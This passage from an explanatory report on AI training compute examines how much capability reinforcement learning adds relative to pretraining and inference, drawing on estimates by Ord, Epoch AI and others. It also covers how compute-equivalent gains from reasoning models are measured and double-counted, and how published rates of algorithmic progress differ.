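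The total excludes compute used for abandoned experiments, because they improve the final model only through what people learned from them. The guidelines do not mention failed RL runs, but the same reasoning would exclude a run that the developer discarded completely. If the developer continued training from a partly trained model that the run produced, the compute used to reach that point would count.

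RL compute can now push a model over the threshold of 1e25 FLOP. A model with 6e24 FLOP of pretraining stays well below it if RL adds 1%, but reaches 1.2e25 if RL uses as much compute as pretraining. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. Developers can measure how efficiently their own chips ran, but an outsider who knows only the chip hours has to assume an efficiency. Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL together run from 1 to 20% of peak speed, so the outsider's estimate could vary 20-fold.

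Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal from MIRI's technical governance team to set a separate limit for post-training. It would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL would exceed the post-training limit but R1's would not, although V3's pretraining, at about 3e24 FLOP, would exceed the general limit. Ruiloba Portilla's main concern about such limits is that a developer could have a model reason at length, train a new model on the results and repeat the process. Most of the compute would then be inference, which a limit on training runs might not cover. The Commission's rule would include that inference compute as long as the developer kept the data private.

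## How much capability more reinforcement learning buys

Now that reinforcement learning (RL) takes up a large share of training compute at some developers, another tenfold increase is expensive, and its value depends on how much it improves the model. The best-known estimate, by Ord, is pessimistic. He calculates that matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining would take about a million times as much RL. His calculation combines a comparison of two OpenAI charts with the older ratio between inference and training compute, and a small change in either changes the result enormously.

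### Ord's comparison of slopes

OpenAI published two charts with o1 that show accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, one against reinforcement learning (RL) compute and the other against inference compute. Each covers about two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. More inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per OOM, while more RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per OOM.

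Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many OOMs for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference, so it should take 100², or 10,000, times as much RL. Without the rounding, the inference slope is about 1.8 times the RL slope, and the same gain should take about 4,300 times as much RL.

Results from other models partly support the inference slope. Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles also improve at a rate that would raise their scores from 20% to 80% with about 100 times as much inference. Ord acknowledges that other combinations of model and benchmark level off early or improve more slowly.

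He had fewer curves to compare for RL. OpenAI's launch video for o3 included one covering four OOMs, three from o1's training and one from o3's. Accuracy on a different version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM, which is close to the slope on the o1 chart.

Ord also compared finished models. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. That saves about half an OOM of inference, as his ratio predicts for one OOM of RL. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark. This would fit the ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not published the amount. In both cases the newer model probably also had better training data and algorithms, which may account for part of the saving.

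An exchange rate between RL and inference also can't cover every task, even with more data. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But more RL also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's, so no exchange rate applies to those tasks. Epoch AI accepts Ord's reply that RL achieves this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.

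### From a hundredfold to a millionfold

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord started from the step between one early GPT model and the next, which took about 2 OOMs of pretraining compute. He took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson a ratio of 1.5 OOMs of inference for each OOM of training, and then applied his own ratio of 2:

2 OOMs of pretraining × 1.5 × 2 = 6 OOMs of RL

Six OOMs is a factor of a million. Because the two ratios multiply an exponent, modest errors in them become very large errors in the answer. The table shows how much RL would match 100 times as much pretraining under different assumptions. The rows cover the range of inference ratios that earlier estimates support, and the last column assumes that RL improves a model as much per OOM as inference does.

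| OOMs of inference per OOM of pretraining | 2 OOMs of RL per OOM of inference | 1.8 OOMs (Ord's figures unrounded) | 1 OOM (equal slopes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 63,000 times | 21,000 times | 250 times |
| 1.5 | 1 million times | 250,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 100 million times | 16 million times | 10,000 times |

The largest and smallest entries differ by a factor of 400,000. The calculation also combines largely unrelated measurements. The ratio of 1.5 comes mostly from board games and repeated sampling, and the ratio of 2 comes from a mathematics exam, while each new GPT generation improved at almost everything. The longest RL curve Ord had covers four OOMs, not six.

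Ord used the millionfold figure to argue that RL could not deliver another step of that size. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI reported for Grok 4, a millionfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by about 500,000 (Ord rounded this up to a million). To illustrate the scale, he imagined xAI replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity.

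That conclusion depends on the ratios. If 250 times as much RL were enough, total training compute would have to grow 125-fold. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for the largest training runs, this would take about three and a half years. This increase would be very expensive, but developers have managed increases of that size before.

### Information per FLOP

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord had already given a reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. A well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token then provides only about 3 bits.

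In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If it had a probability p of succeeding, the result provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% and only 0.08 when p is 1%, so a model learns little from tasks it almost always fails or almost always completes.

Ord assumed that 10,000 tokens was a reasonable length for an attempt in the o1 period. At one bit per attempt, each token provides 0.0001 bits, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. He guessed that an attempt needs a million tokens for the hardest software tasks o3 could do, which take a person about an hour and a half. Each token then provides about 3 million times less information than in pretraining. Since a token takes a broadly similar amount of compute in both kinds of training, the information per FLOP differs by about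 as much.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Developers can give partial credit, which provides more information than a pass-or-fail grade. Knowing whether a task succeeded may also be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

The argument also explains RL's shallower slope only if RL's compute disadvantage grows during training. If RL needed exactly 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be four OOMs further to the right but just as steep.

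Longer answers could have that effect. Suppose a model's answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did get longer during training, but OpenAI has not released comparable data for o1. If longer answers are the cause, a developer could recover some of the slope by controlling answer length.

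### Whether fewer bits mean less capability

Several experiments test how much a model can gain from so little information. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. The number of extra parameters limits how much the model can store from this training.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The company trained it on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA, with about 3 million parameters, performed as well as training the entire model.

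By the same count, R1-Zero's entire RL run provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Ord's figures for GPT-4 (3 bits for each of about 10 trillion tokens) imply that its pretraining provided nearly 6 million times as much. Yet RL helped produce DeepSeek-R1's gain of almost 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Starting with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used RL to adjust as few as 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

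| Parameters trained | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

Training only a few parameters worked much less well when the model learned by copying example solutions instead of through RL. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the model scored 76% before this training. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91% with RL and 83% with copying. Morris and colleagues suggest that copying forces a model to store irrelevant details of each solution, because nothing in the example marks which parts matter. In RL, features that lead to success recur with the reward, and the rest average out.

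The GSM8K gain may be smaller than it looks. The untrained model scores 88% in another comparison in the same paper, so some of the rise from 76% may reflect only a change in answer format. Qwen models may also have been pretrained on similar problems. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main RL comparison because of this risk, and its results are consistent with the paper's.

Fewer bits therefore do not necessarily mean a small gain. But 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so the knowledge the model used must have come from pretraining. These experiments show that RL is efficient when the base model is close to having a skill, but they provide no evidence that it is as efficient when the model is far from having one.

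The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this idea, which it labels speculative. Most of the information in pretraining concerns details that don't affect whether the model can do a given task, whereas the single bit from an RL attempt directly concerns that ability. RL can therefore improve performance on the chosen task quickly, sometimes within ten steps, while doing little for other tasks. It also fails if the base model almost never succeeds. Developers deal with this through "mid-training", which is next-token prediction on text that resembles the target task, so that the model already succeeds some of the time when RL begins.

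Ord similarly suspects that RL's low information content limits the breadth of what models learn, but not how good they become at the tasks developers choose. For example, DeepMind's Go programs were superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had many abilities that their developers had not aimed for, and Ord expects RL to produce fewer of these unplanned abilities. If he is right, the slope on AIME is a poor guide to general capability, because mathematics is one of the subjects developers chose for RL.

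### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI found it hard to draw strong conclusions from Ord's slopes because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, each slope rests on a handful of points, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord can answer the objection about the axes, because another version of the o1 charts includes relative compute figures and confirms that both charts cover a hundredfold range, but the slopes still rest on very little data.

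Epoch AI's more important objection is that developers have probably become better at RL since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently then because it was a small part of the training cost. Later improvements, especially better and more varied training tasks, may have made the slope steeper. As evidence that slopes can change, Epoch AI cites a study in which one RL recipe improves more than twice as fast per OOM as GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1.

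If OpenAI's slope had doubled in the same way, RL would be about as effective per OOM as inference, and Ord's figure of one million would fall to about 1,000. However, Epoch AI points out that the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI may also have had less room to improve, since o1's training may already have been more efficient than GRPO.

Epoch AI also points out that Ord's inference slopes mostly reflect longer reasoning and leave out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best. Including these methods could support Ord's argument by making inference look even better relative to RL.

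### The ScaleRL curves

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study Epoch AI cites, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked for an RL recipe with predictable returns. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then tested each component by replacing it with the original version in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours.

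To measure progress, they set aside 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular points in training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the share that the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

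The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000 and gave a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave an impossible ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data.

Because of this shape, the gain from ten times as much RL depends on how much the model has already had. On the fitted curve for the longest run, increasing RL from 3,000 to 30,000 GPU-hours raises the model from 10% to 85% of its possible gain. Another tenfold increase, to 300,000, would add only the remaining 15%. Ord assumes that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle part of a similar S-curve. If so, extending them past that part would overstate the gains from more RL, unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

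Developers have several ways to do that:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 61% | 2,542 |
| Longer answers | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 |

Repeated runs suggest the ceiling has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gains from longer answers and larger batches are modest but probably real. Both changes take over four times as much compute to reach the halfway point. The larger model did much better and passed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

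The algorithm also matters. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model improved. Replacing one component of Khatri and colleagues' full recipe with an older version made little difference to the ceiling, and going back to an earlier loss function reduced B only from 2.01 to 1.77. The twofold difference in slope that Epoch AI highlights comes from comparing whole recipes, so a developer that had already adopted most of these improvements should not expect to double its slope again this way.

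The ceilings also apply only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A leading company changes both between releases, so its progress can be steadier than that of any single run. But its extra RL then depends on other spending. A larger model needs more pretraining, and longer answers make the model more expensive to use, which is Ord's complaint about inference.

### How pretraining changes the return on RL

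Khatri and colleagues left the link between pretraining and RL for later work. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured it using chess, where they could afford to vary both. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they found that

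score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ RL compute − log₁₀ reference compute)

The first term means that a model with a lower pretraining loss scores higher after the same amount of RL. In the second term, g is the gain from each OOM of RL, and it increased with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84). Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

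This is a problem for any fixed exchange rate between RL and pretraining, including Ord's. If more pretraining makes each OOM of RL more valuable, the two are partly complements, and a sensible developer would not choose between a hundredfold increase in pretraining and the amount of RL that could replace it.

Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate the best way to divide a training budget. They found that RL should get about 20% of the compute for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. The share rose with the total budget.

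Ord's estimate gives a similar answer. If 6 OOMs of RL match 2 OOMs of pretraining, pretraining has three times the slope of RL. When the gains from the two stages add, compute is best split in proportion to the slopes, which gives RL a quarter. Over the full range of assumptions in the earlier table, RL's best share is between 20% and 45%, a much narrower range than 250 to 100 million. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in both stages gives the same gain as about 1.33 OOMs of pretraining alone. RL would therefore add a third to the gain from a larger training budget, even if it could never replace pretraining.

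The agreement on the split may be a coincidence. The largest budget in the chess calculation was 1e21 FLOP, about 1/500,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The calculation also covers only skills that both stages can teach. A company may give RL a larger share than the calculation's optimum because some skills, such as working through a long software task, hardly appear in ordinary text.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often the chess models solved a puzzle on the first attempt and how often they solved it at least once in 16 attempts. More RL steadily raised the first-attempt rate. In the larger models it barely changed the 16-attempt rate, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. Much of the gain therefore came from making the models more reliable on puzzles they could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes promoted correct moves that the model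 had given less than a 5% chance, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

Other recent work covers inputs that a compute total leaves out. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes an earlier study of models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which found that larger models learned more from the same number of examples and that reusing each problem up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. A shortage of problems may therefore limit RL later than a simple count of them would suggest. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total RL compute roughly constant and varies how much goes to model size, search, learning and feedback. It treats reward quality as something a developer can spend more to improve, so two runs with the same FLOP could produce different gains.

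### Progress since Ord's estimate

Ord's October 2025 essay allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 from a further tenfold increase in RL, after which cheap RL scaling would end. The preprint he posted in November allowed for "another jump or two" from a further 10- or 100-fold increase. He also softened his conclusion that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, writing instead that they may be losing it.

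No company has published the RL compute of a later flagship, so the two limits can be tested only indirectly. On the FrontierMath benchmark, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score in December 2025 with about an eighth as many tokens. Under Ord's rule, ten times as much RL cuts the tokens needed to a third, so achieving this through RL alone would take over 70 times as much RL in eight months. Other changes probably contributed. For instance, GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much as o4-mini's, which suggests a larger model.

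GPT-6 Astra allows a longer but rougher comparison. It scored 166 on the ECI in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score from 13 months earlier. Suppose OpenAI's training budget grew fourfold a year and the whole increase went to RL. If GPT-5 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, RL compute could have grown about 8-fold. If GPT-5 used a tenth as much, it could have grown about 39-fold. Ord thought OpenAI's RL compute was close to its pretraining compute but slightly below it, so the possible increase was probably between these two figures.

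Meta's Llama models gained about 9 ECI points for each OOM of pretraining. By Ord's conversion, an OOM of RL adds a third as much, or 3 points, so the extra RL would account for only 3 to 5 of the 16 points. With the most favourable ratios in the earlier table, it would account for 7 to 12. The rest would have to come from better algorithms, more pretraining or longer reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's score does not refute Ord's claim, which was about how much RL compute alone could achieve at a reasonable cost. The score does show that if OpenAI has exhausted the cheap gains from RL, this was not enough to slow overall progress by September 2026.

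## Expressing the gain from reasoning as extra pretraining compute

A forecaster who can't estimate the gains from reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers separately can treat the move to reasoning models as a single improvement and estimate how much more pretraining compute would have raised scores by the same amount. For the first reasoning models, it would have taken about ten times as much, or one order of magnitude (OOM). But this figure includes the benefit of much longer answers, so adding it to a separate count of inference compute counts some of the gain twice.

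### Measuring the gain

Researchers call the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match a new technique the technique's compute-equivalent gain. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated it for OpenAI's early reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of ordinary GPT models, plotted against pretraining compute. From the curve they read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, and they divided that by the compute behind GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point:

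compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute needed to match o1 / GPT-4o's training compute

To match o1's GPQA Diamond score at its high reasoning setting through pretraining alone, OpenAI would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's compute, but o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. The gains on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, were also on the order of tenfold.

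Ho and Berg repeated the exercise for Anthropic, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. DeepSeek's models allow a rough check, since R1 scores almost 7 points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the Llama models' rate of about 9 points per OOM of pretraining compute, that implies a roughly sixfold gain. This is probably too low, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

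Ho and Berg's method has a similar bias. The GPT models on their curve came out over several years, during which pretraining algorithms also improved. The curve includes the effect of those improvements as if it came from compute, so it rises too steeply and underestimates the pretraining compute needed to match o1's score. Ho and Berg also had few models to work with, and they guessed which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For the largest gains, the comparison is hypothetical because there isn't enough text to pretrain a model on that scale.

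The gain depends heavily on the task. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on all the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks. Scores essentially didn't improve on about 10% of the benchmarks, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, so the compute-equivalent gain on such tasks is close to 1. The share of real work with no gain may well be higher than 10%, because benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers are easy to check.

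### Better training or longer answers

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off. Even with it off, the model did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ho and Berg used this to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Each accounted for about half the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is tenfold, training and longer thinking each multiply effective compute by about 3.2.

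Ho and Berg noted that even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so switching off thinking does not hold answer length constant. Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) by plotting the newer model's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it used. On a logarithmic axis the points lay close to a straight line, which he extended back to the older model's token count. The gap there between the line and the older model's score is the gain from training, with answer length held equal. He attributed the rest of the improvement to the newer model's answers being up to 30 times as long.

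| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The Mock AIME figure is the least reliable because the older model scored close to zero, where scores can't keep following a straight line. Ord found that an S-shaped curve attributes more of that gain to training, but still much less than half. All three rows compare the same two models, and if Anthropic made other improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the effect of RL at equal length was even smaller.

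Ord's correction is right, but his split also depends on the order in which he adds the two changes. He applies the training first, while answers are short, and then lengthens the answers. Suppose someone had instead made the older model write 30 times as much before any RL, and this had raised its MATH score by 5 points. The remaining 29 of the 34 points, or 85%, would then have come from training.

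Nobody has published that test for Claude, but experiments on open models suggest that the older model would have gained little. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model, with a reasoning model of the same size. Even with 256 attempts at each question, the ordinary model did not catch up. Cutting the reasoning model's thinking short lowered its accuracy to the ordinary model's level. *T1* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at several stages of RL and found that the benefit of a larger token limit grew as training continued.

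Most of the gain therefore comes from combining the two causes, and no split between them is uniquely correct. Ord's order is still more useful for forecasting costs, because it separates the improvement users get at the old price per answer from the improvement that requires paying for more tokens in every answer.

### Counting the same gain twice

In a count of OOMs, an improvement belongs under algorithmic efficiency if answers stay the same length, and under inference compute if it comes from longer answers, which take more compute to generate.

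Suppose a tenfold compute-equivalent gain came with answers 30 times as long. The measured gain is 1 OOM. The longer answers add 1.5 OOMs of inference, which Forethought's formula (0.7 OOM of pretraining for each OOM of inference) converts to about 1 OOM of pretraining, but both figures describe the same improvement.

| How the forecaster records it | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
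| All as efficiency | 1.0 OOM | 0 | 1.0 OOM |
| All as inference | 0 | 1.0 OOM | 1.0 OOM |
| Ho and Berg's even split | 0.5 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 1.0 OOM |
| Ord's split for MATH | 0.2 OOM | 0.8 OOM | 1.0 OOM |
| In full under both | 1.0 OOM | 1.0 OOM | 2.0 OOMs |

Ord measured his shares in percentage points, so converting them to OOMs gives approximate values. The last row shows a hundredfold gain, but the benchmarks showed a tenfold one. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one OOM a year, this error overstates progress by a year. Adding the growth in RL compute would make the error larger, because the model learned to use the extra tokens through RL.

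This mistake is easy to make with published estimates. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen series released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. Treating this as a tenfold gain in efficiency ignores that the newer one is a reasoning model, which writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run even though it is smaller.

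Double counting can also happen between algorithms and hardware. Suppose a developer doubles its number of chips, and the more complicated network reduces the speed they achieve from 60% of their peak to 40%. If its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%, they might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips at the usual 60% has already counted a full doubling, and multiplying by 1.5 would turn it into a tripling. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that this partly explains why Anthropic's Dario Amodei put algorithmic progress at about fourfold a year, though Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

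Even separate improvements can overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a set of changes to small models that would have cut compute by a factor of 21.7 if their individual gains had multiplied, but together they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each period from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain, which would multiply to 44-fold, but they measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

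### From 3 to 60 times a year

Estimates of overall algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates for reasoning alone. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Over four years, the low end compounds to 81 times and the high end to 13 million times, more than 5 OOMs apart. Part of the spread is statistical noise, but the estimates also cover different kinds of progress.

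The figure of about 3 is the pretraining rate from Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. Using the scores of 809 finished models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* This covers only progress that all developers shared. Differences between companies, and between models from one company, were much larger. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

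Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 per year. They took the growth in Epoch Capabilities Index scores and subtracted the part due to compute, which they estimated from the Llama slope. Their central estimate ranged from 4 to 20 depending on which Llama generation they used. They tried to exclude distilled models.

Scher's estimate is the highest and includes the most sources of progress. For a range of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the least training compute that had reached each score by each date, and measured how fast that minimum fell from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. He kept distilled models in the data and tested reasoning models at their highest effort without counting the inference compute. Rates at individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and his own best guess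 was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews most of this work and gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He doubts that public data can support a precise figure, especially for post-training.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
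| Patel and Han | 1.6 times | Pretraining methods and public web data, in small models |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | Pretraining methods, without better data |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | Pretraining only |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 times | Finished models, but only progress shared by all developers |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | about 6 times | Some post-training, without known distilled models |
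| Ho's best guess | about 10 times | All training, including post-training |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | Reasoning training, distillation and better data |

Distillation accounts for some of the difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, a gain of more than 30 times by the usual definition. But someone must train the larger model first, so distillation does not help a developer reach an ability that no model yet has. Scher therefore calls his measure "catch-up" progress. It shows how soon developers with less compute can match an existing ability, whereas forecasting the first AGI requires the rate of progress at the frontier.

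Mertens and colleagues conclude that at the frontier, 80 to 90% of performance comes from the amount of compute. This probably overstates the role of scale. Their frontier runs from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4.5, and they estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two. But GPT-4 came out in the same early period as the Llama model, and by the estimates given earlier, compute grew only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

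Estimates from past models can also be biased because developers choose their compute partly according to how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the companies with the best algorithms also train the largest models, a statistical analysis attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies that are short of chips develop the most efficient methods, the analysis overestimates it. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the rate he and his colleagues published in 2024.

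### Gains that grow with compute

All the yearly rates above rest on the assumption that an algorithm's advantage is the same at every scale, but it often changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where C is the compute the older method uses and C/f(C) is the compute the newer method needs to match it. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

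On these figures, the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the progress from 2012 to 2023 in logarithmic terms. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. The large numbers are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped about 5 OOMs below the compute of 2023. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5 times, compared with 10 to 50 times for the transformer in large models.

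Growth in compute alone can therefore produce an apparent rate of progress. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers of one fixed design, a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to grow by 63% a year, even though it is constantly twice that of an ordinary transformer.

A real case at small scale also suggests slow progress. Byrnes notes that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of about 100, which includes the effect of better data, is an improvement of 1.9 times a year.

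The gain from reasoning training probably depends on scale too. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, and Shen and colleagues found in chess experiments that RL improved models more when they had been pretrained for longer. The tenfold gain applies to models about as strong as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could be larger for a stronger base model, and a forecaster can't assume that it would persist if growth in pretraining stopped.

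### What a single effective-compute figure can mean

Forecasters still publish single yearly rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10 times a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with more than 10 times a year from pretraining and multiplies it by 3 for post-training, for a total of over 30 times a year. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Compounded over four years, it adds 1.9 OOMs, about as much as the growth in physical compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

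For ordinary models, effective compute had a reasonably clear meaning. The main complication was that its value depended on the reference method and the scale. Reasoning models add a more serious complication because they need less training compute but more inference compute to reach a given score. Combining both changes into a single number requires an assumption about how much inference compute is equivalent to a unit of training compute, and that ratio varies from task to task.

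Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps the two kinds of efficiency apart for this reason. He asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips, which depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. He therefore needs to know how fast inference compute per task is falling, and he gives the most weight to an estimate of 3.2 times a year. A model that reached the same score with a tenth of the training compute but 30 times the tokens would be less efficient on his measure but ten times as efficient on Scher's.

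A figure for effective compute is still usable if the forecaster states the reference model, the benchmark, the scale and the number of tokens allowed per task. Stating the token limit also prevents the double counting, because the forecaster can count progress at a fixed number of tokens as algorithmic and any gain from more tokens as inference. On Ord's figures, that would attribute between a tenth and two-fifths of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to algorithms. None of the yearly rates in the table above holds tokens fixed for reasoning models. A forecaster who also counts inference should therefore use a rate that excludes reasoning, such as the 3 times a year for pretraining, and separately add the gain from RL at an equal number of tokens.

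## Task time horizons and how fast they grow

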